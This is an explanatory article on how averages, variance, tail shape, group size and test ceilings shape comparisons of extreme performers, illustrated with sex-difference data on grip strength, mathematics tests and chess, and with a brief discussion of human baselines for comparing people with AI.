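# When averages predict extremes, and how ceilings distort comparisons between people and AI

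## Averages, spread, extremes and ceilings: the basic ideas

Comparisons between groups of people, animals or computer programs usually start from averages. One school outscores another in mathematics, or a language model (a program trained on very large collections of writing to produce text) earns higher marks for originality than the average volunteer. Many practical questions are about extremes, such as which group will contain the best performers, how rare the worst cases are, and how far a new performer could surpass the best so far. Besides the averages, answering them requires knowing how much the members of each group vary, how quickly extreme members become rare, how many members there are, and whether the test or task limits how high results can go. Depending on those facts, the same difference between two averages can accompany a large imbalance among the top performers, almost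 none, or one that favors the group with the lower average.

### Averages and spread

The mean of a set of scores is their sum divided by their number. The variance is the average of the scores' squared distances from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation (SD), measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. Suppose four pupils score 90, 90, 110 and 110 on a test, and four others score 80, 80, 120 and 120. Both groups have a mean of 100, but the first group has an SD of 10 and the second an SD of 20. The variance ratio is one group's variance divided by the other's. Dividing the second group's variance by the first's gives 400/100, or 4. A ratio of 1 means equal spread.

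A gap of ten points between two means is large if scores within each group rarely differ by more than five, and small if they often differ by fifty. The standardised difference, d (often called Cohen's d), therefore divides the gap between the means by the SD within the groups. If the groups have different SDs, the usual divisor is the square root of the average of the two variances. Dividing by the SD also assumes an interval scale, on which a unit means the same amount everywhere, as with degrees Celsius. Exam marks may not meet this condition, since going from 85 to 95 can take far more extra knowledge than going from 50 to 60.

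Most calculations about groups assume that scores follow the normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape that arises when many small independent influences add up. Adult height comes close to it. About 68% of a normal group lies within 1 SD of the mean, 95% within 2 and 99.7% within 3. About 16% of the group lies more than 1 SD above the mean, 2.3% more than 2 SD above and 0.13% more than 3 SD above. Only about 1 member in 32,000 lies more than 4 SD above the mean, and 1 in 3.5 million more than 5. Each further SD reduces the remaining share by a larger factor than the one before, and most of what follows about extremes depends on this.

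### How small differences grow in the tails

The tail of a distribution is the part beyond some high or low threshold. The tail ratio of two groups is the share of one group above the threshold divided by the share of the other group above it. For normal groups it takes one line to compute. Write Q(z) for the share of a normal curve that lies more than z SDs above its mean. If group A has mean m₁ and SD s₁, and group B has mean m₂ and SD s₂, then the tail ratio of B to A at a threshold c is

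Q((c − m₂)/s₂) ÷ Q((c − m₁)/s₁).

If group A has mean 0 and SD 1, and group B has mean 0.2 and SD 1, then d = 0.2. This difference is small, since a random member of B beats a random member of A about 56% of the time. The share above a threshold of 3 is Q(3), or 0.135%, for A and Q(2.8), or 0.256%, for B, a ratio of about 1.9. At a threshold of 4, the ratio is about 2.3. If both groups instead have mean 0 but B's SD is 10% larger, a variance ratio of 1.21, the share of B above 3 is Q(3/1.1), or 0.319%, and the ratio is about 2.4. At 4, it is about 4.4.

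| Threshold (SDs above A's mean) | Tail ratio, B's mean higher by 0.2 | Tail ratio, B's SD larger by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 9.6 |

Near the middle, the small shift in the mean matters more than the extra spread. Somewhere above 2 SD the extra spread starts to matter more, and far out it matters much more. Voracek, Mohr and Hagmann (2013), in *On the Importance of Tail Ratios for Psychological Science*, argue for reasons like these that psychologists should look at tail ratios as well as d. The usual measures of effect size draw mainly on data around the centre, so a researcher who relies on them can miss a marked imbalance among extreme scorers. Voracek and colleagues also point out that a difference in variance produces such imbalances even when the means are equal and d is zero.

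Differences in mean and in spread can also favour different groups. Suppose one group has mean 0.5 and SD 1, and a wider group has mean 0 and SD 1.3. A study of the two would report a d of about 0.43 in favour of the group with the higher mean, and 31% of that group lies above 1, against 22% of the wider group. The shares above a threshold c are equal when c is the same number of SDs above each mean, that is, when (c − 0.5)/1 = c/1.3. This gives c ≈ 2.17, with just under 5% of each group above it. At higher thresholds the wider group has the larger share, 1.7 times the other group's above 3 and 4.5 times above 4.

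Fox and Hill (2021) prove in *A Note on Over- and Under-Representation Among Populations with Normally-Distributed Traits* that, for any two different normal distributions, one dominates the other in the upper tail, with a tail ratio that grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the SDs differ, the group with the larger SD dominates, whatever the means are. If the SDs are equal, the group with the higher mean dominates. Among any finite number of different normal groups, exactly one eventually dominates all the others. The proof compares the heights of two curves at a score x. Their ratio is an exponential whose exponent contains a term in x², which comes from the difference in spread, and a term in x, which involves the means. For large x, the x² term outgrows the rest. When the SDs are equal, the x² term vanishes and the difference in means determines which group dominates.

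Fox and Hill illustrate the result with two equally large groups, one with mean 100 and SD 10, the other with mean 101 and SD 11. They estimate that the second group makes up about 82% of the top 0.1% of the whole population. A calculation using normal distributions gives closer to 79%, which is still almost four people from the second group for every one from the first, even though few people would notice the differences between the groups in a classroom.

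However, "eventually" and "far enough out" can refer to a point beyond any real population. Suppose the wider group has an SD only 1% larger than the other's and a mean half an SD lower. The theorem still holds, but the shares cross only at about 50 SD, and no population that could exist would have a member that extreme. In practice, the group with the higher mean is ahead everywhere. Whether a difference in spread can reverse a difference in means among real people therefore depends on the sizes of both, and has to be calculated.

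In *Unevenness at the edges*, Trencseni (2020) extends the example with d = 0.2 to a cutoff of 5.2 SD. About 1 in 10 million of the lower group and 1 in 3.5 million of the higher group score above it, a ratio of 2.9 to 1. He then warns against inferring a difference in means from an uneven top. Unequal access to training, or a selection process that favours one group, can produce the same imbalance. This caution is especially important for sex differences, where writers have used these formulas most.

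### The shape of the tail

The results so far assume a normal curve. With an exponential tail instead, the share above a threshold falls by the same fraction for every further unit. If the share above c is e^(−c/s), where s sets how slowly the tail falls, then moving the whole group up by an amount a changes the share to e^(−(c−a)/s). That is e^(a/s) times as large, whatever the value of c. In Trencseni's example, s = 0.5 and a = 0.2, so the ratio is about 1.5 however high the threshold is. For an exponential group with an SD of 1, a shift of 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.22 at 3 SD, 4 SD and 40 SD. A difference in means therefore does not by itself produce the growing imbalance in the table above, which also depends on the shape of the normal curve.

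Tails can fall even more slowly. In a power law, doubling the threshold divides the share above it by a fixed number, so very large values keep turning up. Statisticians call such tails heavy. They call a tail thin or light if extreme values become rare very fast, as they do in the normal curve. QuantEcon's *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, an introductory lecture for economists, uses the normal distribution as its standard example of a light tail. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve well known in physics, has a very heavy tail. About 6% of its values are more than five units of spread above the centre, as Fox and Hill note, while the normal curve has about 0.00003% there.

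In a heavy-tailed distribution, a shift of the whole group matters less as the threshold rises. Fox and Hill compare two Cauchy distributions, one centred at 0 with a spread of 1 and the other centred at 0.5 with a spread of 0.5. As the threshold rises, the proportion of the wider group above it approaches twice that of the narrower group, which is the ratio of their spreads. The narrower group's higher centre has no lasting effect, and neither group ever makes up nearly all of the extreme cases.

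| Tail | Tail ratio after moving a group up by a fixed amount | Tail ratio after widening a group by a fixed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | grows without limit | grows without limit, and faster |
| Exponential | stays constant | grows without limit |
| Power law | falls back towards 1 | settles at a constant |

Predicting extremes from averages therefore requires knowing which row applies, and ordinary data seldom show this. For example, Student's t curve with ten degrees of freedom, rescaled so that its SD is 1, is symmetrical and bell-shaped but has a power-law tail. About 14.5% of it lies above 1 SD, against 15.9% for the normal curve, and 2.5% lies above 2 SD, against 2.3%. In a study of 200 people, one would expect 4.9 of them above 2 SD under the t curve and 4.6 under the normal curve, a difference too small for a study of that size to detect. The t curve has 19 times the normal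 share above 4 SD and about 400 times the normal share above 5 SD, but a sample of ordinary size rarely includes the extreme observations needed to tell the curves apart.

Fox and Hill are more optimistic. They think it is very easy in practice to tell a normal curve from a Cauchy curve, because only about 50% of Cauchy values lie within one unit of spread and 70% within two, compared with 68% and 95% for the normal curve. They are right about those two curves, but the Cauchy is an extreme case that looks different even near its centre. Distributions between the two are harder to tell apart. Heyde and Kou, in *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, report that researchers in finance and telecommunications disagree considerably over whether tails are of exponential or power type, and that the distinction is surprisingly difficult to make with popular methods. Both fields have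 far more data than most psychological studies. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, works from the largest observations instead of the middle, but it also needs assumptions about values beyond those observed.

There is evidence that the normal assumption often fails well before the tails. In *Surprising Implications of Differences in Locations Versus Differences in Means*, Trafimow, Roth and colleagues (2023) collected 51 social science data sets and described each experimental condition with both a normal curve and a skew normal curve, which allows one side to be longer than the other. The skew normal curve has a "location" in place of the mean. By the most conservative count, the difference in locations ran in the opposite direction to the difference in means in 31% of the data sets. The values of d under the two descriptions differed by a median of 0.37, which is larger than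 many published effects. The researchers say they chose the data sets haphazardly, so the 31% is not an estimate for social science as a whole. But the results do show that a mean and an SD give a complete description only if the curve is normal.

### The best of many

A tail ratio compares shares, so the sizes of the groups do not affect it. The identity of the single best performer depends on size as well. The expected maximum is the average value of the best result among n draws from a distribution, and it rises with n, because more draws mean more chances of an unusual one. For n independent draws from a normal curve with mean 0 and SD 1 it equals

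n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) the share of the curve below x. In words: any of the n draws may be the best, it takes the value x with density φ(x), and the other n − 1 must all fall below x.

The integral has no simple solution, but computers evaluate it easily. A University of Washington table puts the expected maximum at 0.56 SD above the mean for two draws and 1.54 for ten. For a hundred draws, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an expected distance of 5.015 SD between the highest and the lowest. Because the curve is symmetrical, the expected maximum is half of that, about 2.5. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives 3.85 for ten thousand draws, 4.86 for a million and 6.09 for a billion. Going from a hundred draws to ten thousand therefore raises the expected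 maximum by 1.3 SD, while going from ten thousand to a million raises it by only 1.0.

Textbooks often replace the integral with the approximation √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. DasGupta and colleagues recommend against using it unless n is enormous. For a million draws, it gives 5.26 SD instead of 4.86, and a score at 5.26 is about eight times rarer than one at 4.86. A much better shortcut is the score with a fraction 0.56/n of the area under the curve above it, which is 4.87 for a million draws.

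*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that the expected maximum for a normal group with any other mean and SD is the standard normal value for that group size, multiplied by the SD, plus the mean. Group size can therefore outweigh a difference in averages. If a group of 10,000 has a mean of 0.5 and a group of a million has a mean of 0, both with an SD of 1, the expected best is 0.5 + 3.85 = 4.35 in the smaller group and 4.86 in the larger one. The larger group will usually contain the highest scorer, although its average is lower and a smaller share of its members exceed any given threshold. This calculation applies to one measure at a time. The highest case on one measure is often not the highest on a related one, a tendency known as the tails coming apart.

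The shape of the tail matters here too. For an exponential distribution with an SD of 1, the expected best of a hundred draws is 4.2 SD above the mean, and the expected best of a million is 13.4 SD above it. For the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, DasGupta and colleagues derive the median of the maximum instead. It grows in proportion to the number of draws, from about 46 units of spread for a hundred draws to about 459,000 for a million.

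Comparisons between people and AI systems run into this at once, because they need a human baseline, that is, the people whose results serve as the yardstick. These can be average people, experts or the best in the world. Imagine a program that scores 3 SD above the human mean on some normally distributed skill. It would usually beat the best of a hundred volunteers, whose expected score is 2.5. In a population of a million, about 1,350 people would still be better. "Better than the best human in the study" and "better than the best human" can thus be far apart, and the distance depends on how many people took part and how the researchers recruited them. (Experts are not random draws from the population, so the expected maximum gives only a rough guide to how good a panel of them will be.)

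### Ceilings in tests and ceilings in tasks

So far, every score could rise as high as the performer's ability allowed, but in practice scores often have an upper limit. A ceiling effect occurs when measured differences shrink near the top of a scale, and it has two different causes.

A measurement ceiling is a limit in the test. If a mathematics exam has no questions hard enough to separate the best candidates, they all get full marks, even though one may know far more than another. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated this by raising the candidates' average ability step by step while keeping the questions the same. When 0.2% of candidates had perfect scores, the rank correlation between true and estimated ability in the top fifth was about 0.54, where 1 would mean the estimates put them in the right order. When 24.7% had perfect scores,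 the correlation was about 0.28, and the number of distinct estimates in the top fifth had fallen from 369 to 43. A different scoring scale with a fixed upper bound did no better. No rescaling can separate two candidates who both got everything right, because their answers contain no information about which of them is stronger.

A full mark establishes a lower limit on a student's performance. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026), which analyzes a university class where many scores were near 100, therefore treats marks at the boundary as "censored" observations. A student with 100 performed at a level of 100 or higher, and the statistical model does not specify how much higher.

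A task ceiling is a limit set by the task itself, and no performer, however able, can do much better than it allows. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, and even a player of unlimited intelligence could not force a win against either of them. A harder examination would not reveal a better performance, because none is possible. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the task ceiling.

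A task can leave little headroom for two reasons. People may already do it almost perfectly, as with reading clear print aloud or adding two-digit numbers. Or it may be a task that nobody can do well. No one can predict the toss of a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, so the ceiling is 50% and every adult already reaches it. This second case is easy to overlook because a score of 50% seems to leave a lot of room for improvement. Headroom depends on where the ceiling is, which may be well below full marks.

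Sometimes one can calculate where the ceiling is. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) does so for programs that mark school essays. Researchers judge such a program by how closely its marks agree with those of human markers, who make chance errors that no program can predict. From the reliability of the human marks, the paper derives the highest agreement that even an ideal program could reach, and the lower agreement reached by a program whose errors are about as large as a single human marker's. The gap between the two figures is the range in which a program can measurably outperform one human marker. The limit is a task ceiling if the task is to reproduce these particular marks, but a measurement ceiling if the task is to judge how good the essays are. In the second case, averaging over more markers would raise it.

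### What a cap does to equal gaps

A hypothetical example shows how a ceiling distorts comparisons. Three groups (low, middle and high) have normally distributed scores with true means of 0, 1 and 2 and an SD of 1, so the true gaps between adjacent groups are equal. The test records every score above 1 as exactly 1, which puts about 16% of the low group, 50% of the middle group and 84% of the high group at the cap. Each group's measured mean is 1 minus its members' average shortfall from the cap, counting those at the cap as zero. The average shortfall is 1.08 for the low group, 0.40 for the middle group and 0.08 for the high group, so the measured means are −0.08, 0.60 and 0.92.

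| Group | True mean | Share at the cap | Measured mean | Measured SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 16% | −0.08 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| High | 2 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.26 |

The measured gap between the low and middle groups is 0.68, and the gap between the middle and high groups is 0.32. Progress does not slow down after the middle group, but someone who saw only the test results would conclude that it slows sharply.

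The cap also compresses the spread. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort*, a study of mental performance at different ages, tested this on simulated scores by recording everything above 33 as 33. The mean came out too low, the median (the score of the middle person) was more accurate, and the variance was badly wrong. The same happens here. The middle group's variance divided by the low group's is 1 for the true scores but 0.45 for the measured ones. The measured medians for the low, middle and high groups are 0, 1 and 1. The first two are correct, but the third is too low because more than half of the high group is at the cap.

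Because a ceiling shrinks the spread along with the gaps, it distorts d less than it distorts the raw difference. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016), written for education researchers who measure learning with tests before and after a course, counts this in favour of d. In the example, d corrects only part of the distortion. It is 0.93 between the low and middle groups and 0.70 between the middle and high groups, when the true value is 1 in both cases. The result also depends on which SD is used as the divisor. Dividing the gap between the middle and high groups by the high group's own SD gives 1.21, which overstates the difference.

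The ceiling distorts comparisons of extremes the most. About 0.13% of the low group and 16% of the high group have true scores above 3, a tail ratio of nearly 118. The test records no score above 1, so for high scorers we can compare only the shares at the cap, which are 84% of the high group and 16% of the low group, a ratio of about 5.

The discussion so far treats the cap as a measurement ceiling, which hides real differences in performance above it. If the cap were a task ceiling instead, the measured gaps of 0.68 and 0.32 would be the real gaps in performance. The high group would still have more ability, but the extra ability would improve its performance on this task only a little. The scores are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which kind of ceiling it is. That requires other evidence, such as a harder version of the test on which the groups spread out again,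 or a proof that nothing better is possible, as there is for noughts and crosses.

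## Men and women in grip strength, mathematics tests and chess

Researchers have measured very large numbers of men and women, so comparisons between the sexes show well how averages, spread and group size combine in real data. In grip strength, the averages are so far apart that spread and group size matter little. In school mathematics, the averages are nearly equal, and researchers disagree about spread. In chess, men outnumber women by more than ten to one, and researchers disagree about how much of the men's lead at the top is due to that imbalance alone.

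### Grip strength

In 2007, physiologists published grip strength measurements for 1,654 healthy men and 533 healthy women aged 20 to 25. Each person squeezed a hand-held force meter as hard as possible for 15 seconds. The men averaged 541 newtons and the women 329, or 61% as much. About 90% of the women produced less force than 95% of the men.

If both groups follow normal curves with the same SD, the women's 90th percentile is 1.28 SD above their mean and the men's 5th percentile is 1.64 SD below theirs. These percentiles coincide, so the means are about 2.9 SD apart (d ≈ 2.9). A random woman would have a stronger grip than a random man in about one of every 50 pairs. Half of the men but only about 0.17% of the women would exceed the men's average, so the tail ratio there would already be near 300.

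No realistic difference in spread or group size could reverse this. Even if the women's SD were 20% larger than the men's, women would be as likely as men to exceed a threshold only if it were almost 15 SD above the men's mean. The best of a thousand men is expected to be 3.2 SD above the men's mean, and it would take a group of more than a billion women for the best of them to be expected to match that.

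The physiologists also measured 60 elite female athletes from judo and handball, sports that demand a powerful grip. These women averaged 444 newtons, which corresponded to the 25th percentile of the men. The equal normal curves assumed above would put 444 newtons nearer the 9th percentile, so they describe the real data only roughly. The physiologists concluded that even extremely hard training will rarely take a woman past the middle of the range for men without special training. Grip strength rose with lean body mass, but men and women still differed appreciably after the physiologists took lean mass into account.

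### School mathematics: similar averages, different spreads

In American state mathematics tests, by contrast, boys and girls scored almost the same on average. The No Child Left Behind law required every state to test its pupils in mathematics each year. For *Gender Similarities Characterize Math Performance*, Hyde, Lindberg and colleagues (2008) asked all 50 states for results by sex and received adequate statistics from ten, covering more than 7 million pupils in grades 2 to 11, or roughly ages 7 to 17. They calculated 66 values of d, of which 36 favoured girls, 21 favoured boys and 9 were zero. None reached 0.10, and the weighted average was 0.0065 in boys' favour. At that average, a random boy outscores a random girl 50.2% of the time.

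Boys' scores were somewhat more spread out, with a variance 1.11 to 1.21 times that of girls' scores, depending on the grade. This fits the greater male variability hypothesis, which is more than a century old. According to this hypothesis, men vary more than women in intellectual ability and therefore make up most of the people at the very top, even if the averages are equal.

Hyde and colleagues found that boys' average math score in grade 11 was 0.06 standard deviations above girls', and that the variance of boys' scores was 1.17 times as large. If scores were normally distributed with these values, there would be about 1.5 boys for every girl in the top 5% and 1.9 in the top 1%. Minnesota's data were detailed enough to compare with this prediction.

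| Minnesota, grade 11 | Girls | Boys | Boys' share ÷ girls' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, above 95th percentile | 5.38% | 7.80% | 1.45 |
| White, above 99th percentile | 0.90% | 1.85% | 2.06 |
| Asian American, above 95th percentile | 5.71% | 6.27% | 1.09 |
| Asian American, above 99th percentile | 1.37% | 1.25% | 0.91 |

The ratios of boys to girls among white pupils are close to the prediction. Among Asian American pupils, girls slightly outnumber boys above the 99th percentile, but the sample is small. Hyde and colleagues list 219 Asian American and 3,473 white pupils, which appear to be the numbers above the 95th percentile, since the full groups must have been far larger. If so, only about 48 Asian American pupils scored above the 99th percentile, and chance alone could have moved the ratio anywhere between about 0.5 and 1.6. The result is compatible with equality or a modest surplus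 of boys, but hard to reconcile with the ratio of 2.06 among white pupils. A variance ratio for the whole population can therefore be a poor predictor of the ratio of boys to girls among the top scorers in a particular group.

Hyde and colleagues argue that such ratios are too small to explain how few women become engineers. If a profession required mathematics at the 99th percentile and twice as many boys as girls reached that level, women would make up 33% of it. They made up about 15% of students in American engineering doctoral programmes. The ratio rises with the threshold, so the argument would be weaker if engineering required a much higher level, but few people would claim that every doctoral student in engineering is in the top 0.01%.

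### Testing above grade level

The state tests could not show how boys and girls compare much further up the range of ability. Hyde and colleagues sorted the questions by the depth of knowledge they required, from recall at level 1 to extended reasoning across topics at level 4. In most states and grades, no question reached even level 3, which calls for planning and the use of evidence. Education Week (2008) reported that this lack of hard questions frustrated their attempt to compare boys and girls on complex problems. They turned to the hard questions in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey of pupils' attainment. On those at level 3, boys led by an average d of 0.07 in grade 12 and 0.05 in grade 8. These are also average differences across ordinary pupils, so they are weak evidence about the best one in ten thousand.

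An easy test can still separate pupils at the 90th percentile from pupils at the 99th, as the Minnesota results show. Further up, a measurement ceiling hides any sex difference among the very best pupils.

Talent searches avoid the problem by giving 12-year-olds the SAT, a college admission exam written for pupils about five years older. Most 12-year-olds have not studied much of the mathematics on it, so even very able ones get many questions wrong and their scores spread out again. On the mathematics section, which runs from 200 to 800 points, a score of 500 puts a pupil in roughly the top 0.5% of grade 7, and 700 in roughly the top 0.01%.

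In the early 1980s, the psychologists Camilla Benbow and Julian Stanley reported results for 40,000 such children. There were 2.1 boys for every girl among those scoring 500 or above, 4.1 at 600 or above and 13 at 700 or above. The last figure became famous, and *Sex differences in the right tail of cognitive abilities* (Wai, Cacchio and colleagues, 2010) checked it against 1,173,350 SAT mathematics scores from a talent search at Duke University. These children came mainly from 16 states in the South and Midwest, had already scored in the top 5% on an ordinary test, and included about as many girls as boys.

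| Years | Boys per girl at 500 or above | At 600 or above | At 700 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–85 | 2.61 | 5.82 | 13.50 |
| 1986–90 | 2.15 | 4.67 | 7.60 |
| 1991–95 | 1.95 | 3.04 | 3.87 |
| 1996–2000 | 1.55 | 2.56 | 4.13 |
| 2001–05 | 1.57 | 2.51 | 3.55 |
| 2006–10 | 1.54 | 2.50 | 3.83 |

The data confirm the old ratio and show that it fell by more than two thirds within about ten years, then stayed near 4. The earliest figures are the least certain, because very few girls scored above 700. Wai and colleagues grouped the data into five-year blocks partly because some years had no girls at certain levels. On the ACT, a rival admission exam, the ratio at a level comparable to 700 was 2.60 in 2006–10.

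Wai and colleagues criticise the state tests for their ceiling and argue that the far tail matters more for careers in science than the average does. Yet the two sets of results agree better than the dispute suggests. Hyde and colleagues found a d of −0.02 and a variance ratio of 1.16 in grade 7. Normal curves with those values predict about 2.8 boys for every girl in the top 0.01%, which lies between the recent ACT and SAT ratios. Some of this agreement may be chance, since children in a talent search are not a random sample of their age group. But a population can have an average gap of zero and still have three or four boys for every girl at the extreme.

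### Summers's calculation

In January 2005 Lawrence Summers, then president of Harvard, suggested at a conference that a difference in spread might help explain why so few women held senior posts in science and engineering. The speech caused a public quarrel. The Association for Psychological Science's *Janet Shibley Hyde Sinks Stereotypes With Data* reports that it also prompted the state-test study, and quotes Hyde as saying she sought a grant "to test whether Larry Summers was right".

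Summers took the sex ratio among high-scoring school pupils, calculated the difference in spread that would produce it, and used that difference to estimate the ratio several SDs above the mean, where he thought leading scientists would be found. For example, if boys and girls are equally numerous overall and there are two boys for every girl in the top 5%, that group contains 6.67% of the boys and 3.33% of the girls. If scores are normally distributed, the cutoff is 1.50 SD above the mean for boys and 1.83 SD above the mean for girls. If the means are equal, these are the same distance in points, so the boys' SD must be 1.83/1.50, or 1.22, times the girls'. The same two curves give about 27 boys for every girl in the top one in 10,000.

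Small changes in the starting ratio greatly change the result. Starting from the white pupils' ratio of 1.45 boys to one girl in the top 5%, the same steps give about 5 to 1 in the top one in 10,000. The assumed shape of the tail matters at least as much. Every calculation in the table below starts from two boys to one girl in the top 5% and assumes that the whole imbalance comes from a difference in spread.

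| Shape of the tail | Boys per girl in the top 5% | In the top one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 27 |
| Exponential | 2 | 9 |
| Power law | 2 | 2 |

Scores in the top 5% alone cannot show which row is right. Brancaccio and Gobet (2023) note in their review, *Scientific Explanations of the Performance Gender Gap in Chess and Science*, that IQ scores depart from the normal curve. The talent searches are better evidence here than any extrapolation, because they directly measured children near the one-in-10,000 level. They found about 13 boys for every girl at first, and about 4 later.

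That fall is a serious reason to doubt that the difference in spread between the sexes is fixed. Genes do not change across a population in ten years, so something else must have produced most of the change, perhaps schooling, encouragement or a shift in who took the test. The remaining ratio may have a different cause, and it may not continue to fall. Wai (2013) discusses a later study in which the share of boys in the upper tail of quantitative reasoning seemed to rise over time, and concludes that nobody can predict which way such ratios will move.

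International results are mixed. In PISA, a test of 15-year-olds in many countries, the top 1% in mathematics included at least 1.6 boys for every girl in 36 of 40 countries. *Gene × sex interactions on cognition in the Philadelphia neurodevelopmental cohort* (2026) reviews earlier findings in which men did better on average on spatial tasks and women on verbal ones in every country studied, while the results for mathematics and science varied considerably. *The Heterogeneity and Conditional Effects of Achievement Drivers* (2026) finds slightly higher and more widely spread scores for boys among Portuguese middle school pupils, but does not attribute the difference in spread to any cause, because the study did not measure the possible causes. The general claim that male scores are more spread out is also open to dispute. Brancaccio and Gobet cite a 2010 meta-analysis that, unlike earlier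 work, found no sex difference in the variability of mathematics scores.

The advantage at the top also depends on the subject. In the Duke talent search, roughly as many girls as boys reached 700 on the SAT's verbal section. On the writing section, there were between 0.42 and 0.76 boys for every girl at that level in 2006–10. If boys varied more in every ability, girls would need higher averages, or some other advantage, to lead at the top in writing.

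A single variance ratio also combines both ends of the distribution, so extra boys at the bottom raise the boys' variance even if there are no extra boys at the top. *Sex Differences in Variability for Cognitive Measures* therefore argues that a theory must account separately for the low tail, the high tail and the mean. Genes on the X chromosome, of which males have only one copy, explain why more males than females have an intellectual disability. No known genes explain any male surplus in high intelligence, so we cannot assume that the genetic explanation for the low tail also applies to the high tail.

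### Chess and the number of players

Far fewer women than men play chess, whereas roughly equal numbers take compulsory school tests. Chess players also have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results against rated opponents, so researchers can compare the best men and women without relying on anyone's judgement.

In *Participation Rates and Maximal Performance* (1996), Charness and Gerchak examined whether the effect of group size on the expected maximum could explain men's lead in chess. For several common distributions, they estimated that the expected maximum rises by about 0.7 SD each time the group grows tenfold.

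In *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (2009), Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues applied the argument to the German federation's rating list. According to Chess Daily News' *Why Men Rank Higher than Women at Chess (It's Not Biological)*, the list contained 113,386 men and 7,013 women, a ratio of 16 to 1. The researchers fitted one normal curve to all the ratings and treated the men and the women as random draws from it. They calculated the expected gap between the best man and the best woman, between the second-best of each sex, and so on down to the hundredth. The expected gaps averaged 341 points and the real ones 353. They concluded that the different numbers of male and female players alone account for 96% of the gap, which leaves little to attribute to biology or culture.

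The 96% depends on a formula. Molas (2023), in *Analyzing Gender Gap in Chess*, reproduces it. If the ratings have mean μ and SD σ, the expected rating of the k-th best of n players is approximately

μ + 1.25σ + 0.287σ × [n! / ((n − k)! nᵏ)] × [log n − H(k − 1)],

where H(k − 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1), and H(0) is zero. Molas finds the formula inaccurate, and a comparison with the exact normal values for groups of 113,386 and 7,013 supports him.

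| Rank within each sex | Expected gap by the formula | Expected gap by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 SD | 0.65 SD |
| 50 | 0.98 SD | 0.87 SD |
| 100 | 1.26 SD | 0.94 SD |

The formula gives an average expected gap of about 1.00 SD over the hundred ranks, while the exact calculation gives about 0.86. Reducing the 341 expected points in the same proportion leaves about 294, or 83% of the real gap. The formula's error is largest at the lowest ranks, which may explain why the last 20 or so women in the original analysis did slightly better than expected.

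Knapp (2010) objected to the use of the normal curve to model chess ratings. According to Brancaccio and Gobet, the model of Bilalić and colleagues predicted a rating of 3010 for Germany's strongest player, when no German player was rated above 2700. The real upper tail was thinner than the model's, and in a thinner tail extra players raise the expected best rating by less. A model whose tail is too thick will therefore overestimate how much of the gap between the best men and the best women is due to there being more male players.

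Knapp's alternative, which Smerdon also discusses in *Men, Women and Nigel Short 2*, uses positions in the list. If sex has nothing to do with rank, the women are scattered at random among the 120,399 players, and the expected position of the k-th best woman is k × 120,400/7,014. The best woman should come around 17th and the hundredth-best around 1,717th, whatever the shape of the rating curve. With a model of this kind, Knapp estimated that the difference between the numbers of male and female players explains about two thirds of the gap in Germany. The psychologist Angel Blanch later applied the method to 24 countries and found shares ranging from 53% in Russia to 88% in Slovakia.

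Zaragatski (2014) quotes an official of FIDE, the international chess federation, as saying that women made up 7.6% of the 100,456 players with a FIDE rating but 2% of the world's top 1,000. If rank did not depend on sex, about 76 of the top 1,000 would have been women, but only about 20 were. The same official said that women were roughly 10% of all FIDE members, and measured against that figure the shortfall is larger. The percentage of the gap "explained by participation" therefore depends on whether one counts only rated players or all federation members as participants.

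Molas repeated the comparison for more than 100 countries. Instead of assuming a normal curve, he drew random groups from the actual ratings, matching the numbers of men and women, and compared the gap between the best man and the best woman with the simulated gaps. In about 92% of countries, the actual gap fell within the range that chance could produce. He takes this as evidence that participation largely explains the gap, but the test is weak. The best rating in a small group depends heavily on luck, so the range is wide and the test could easily miss a real difference in any one country. Molas also reports that the actual gap exceeded the expected one in most countries. If participation were the whole explanation, the actual gap should fall below the expected one about as often as above it.

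Averages explain part of the remainder. Brancaccio and Gobet list nine studies of men's and women's average ratings, and in all nine the men's average was higher, by 70 to 230 points. The samples differ too much to compare these figures, since several include only players rated above 2000. Still, a method that draws both sexes from a single curve assumes that their averages are equal, which was not true in these samples.

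Studies disagree about whether men's ratings vary more than women's. The psychologist Robert Howard found that men's SD on the FIDE list was about 19 points higher than women's. Christopher Chabris and Mark Glickman found the opposite among American players aged 15 to 65. *Anyone for chess?* (2026) models only the upper tail of FIDE's lists for January 2026, which contain 14,671 active men and 753 active women. It argues that small differences in variance may explain the gap among the very best players even if the averages are almost the same. The arithmetic is sound, and the earlier example of two groups whose SDs differ by 10% shows the same effect. But the explanation requires a difference in spread that the other studies have not established.

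### Reasoning back from the top

In the talent search of 1981–85, there were 13.5 boys for every girl at the level of the top 0.01%. If scores follow normal curves, any one of three differences could produce this ratio by itself. Boys' average could be 0.63 SD higher, their variance could be 1.39 times girls', or 13.5 times as many boys as girls could have taken the test. Countless combinations of these differences would also fit, so the ratio alone can't show which explanation is right.

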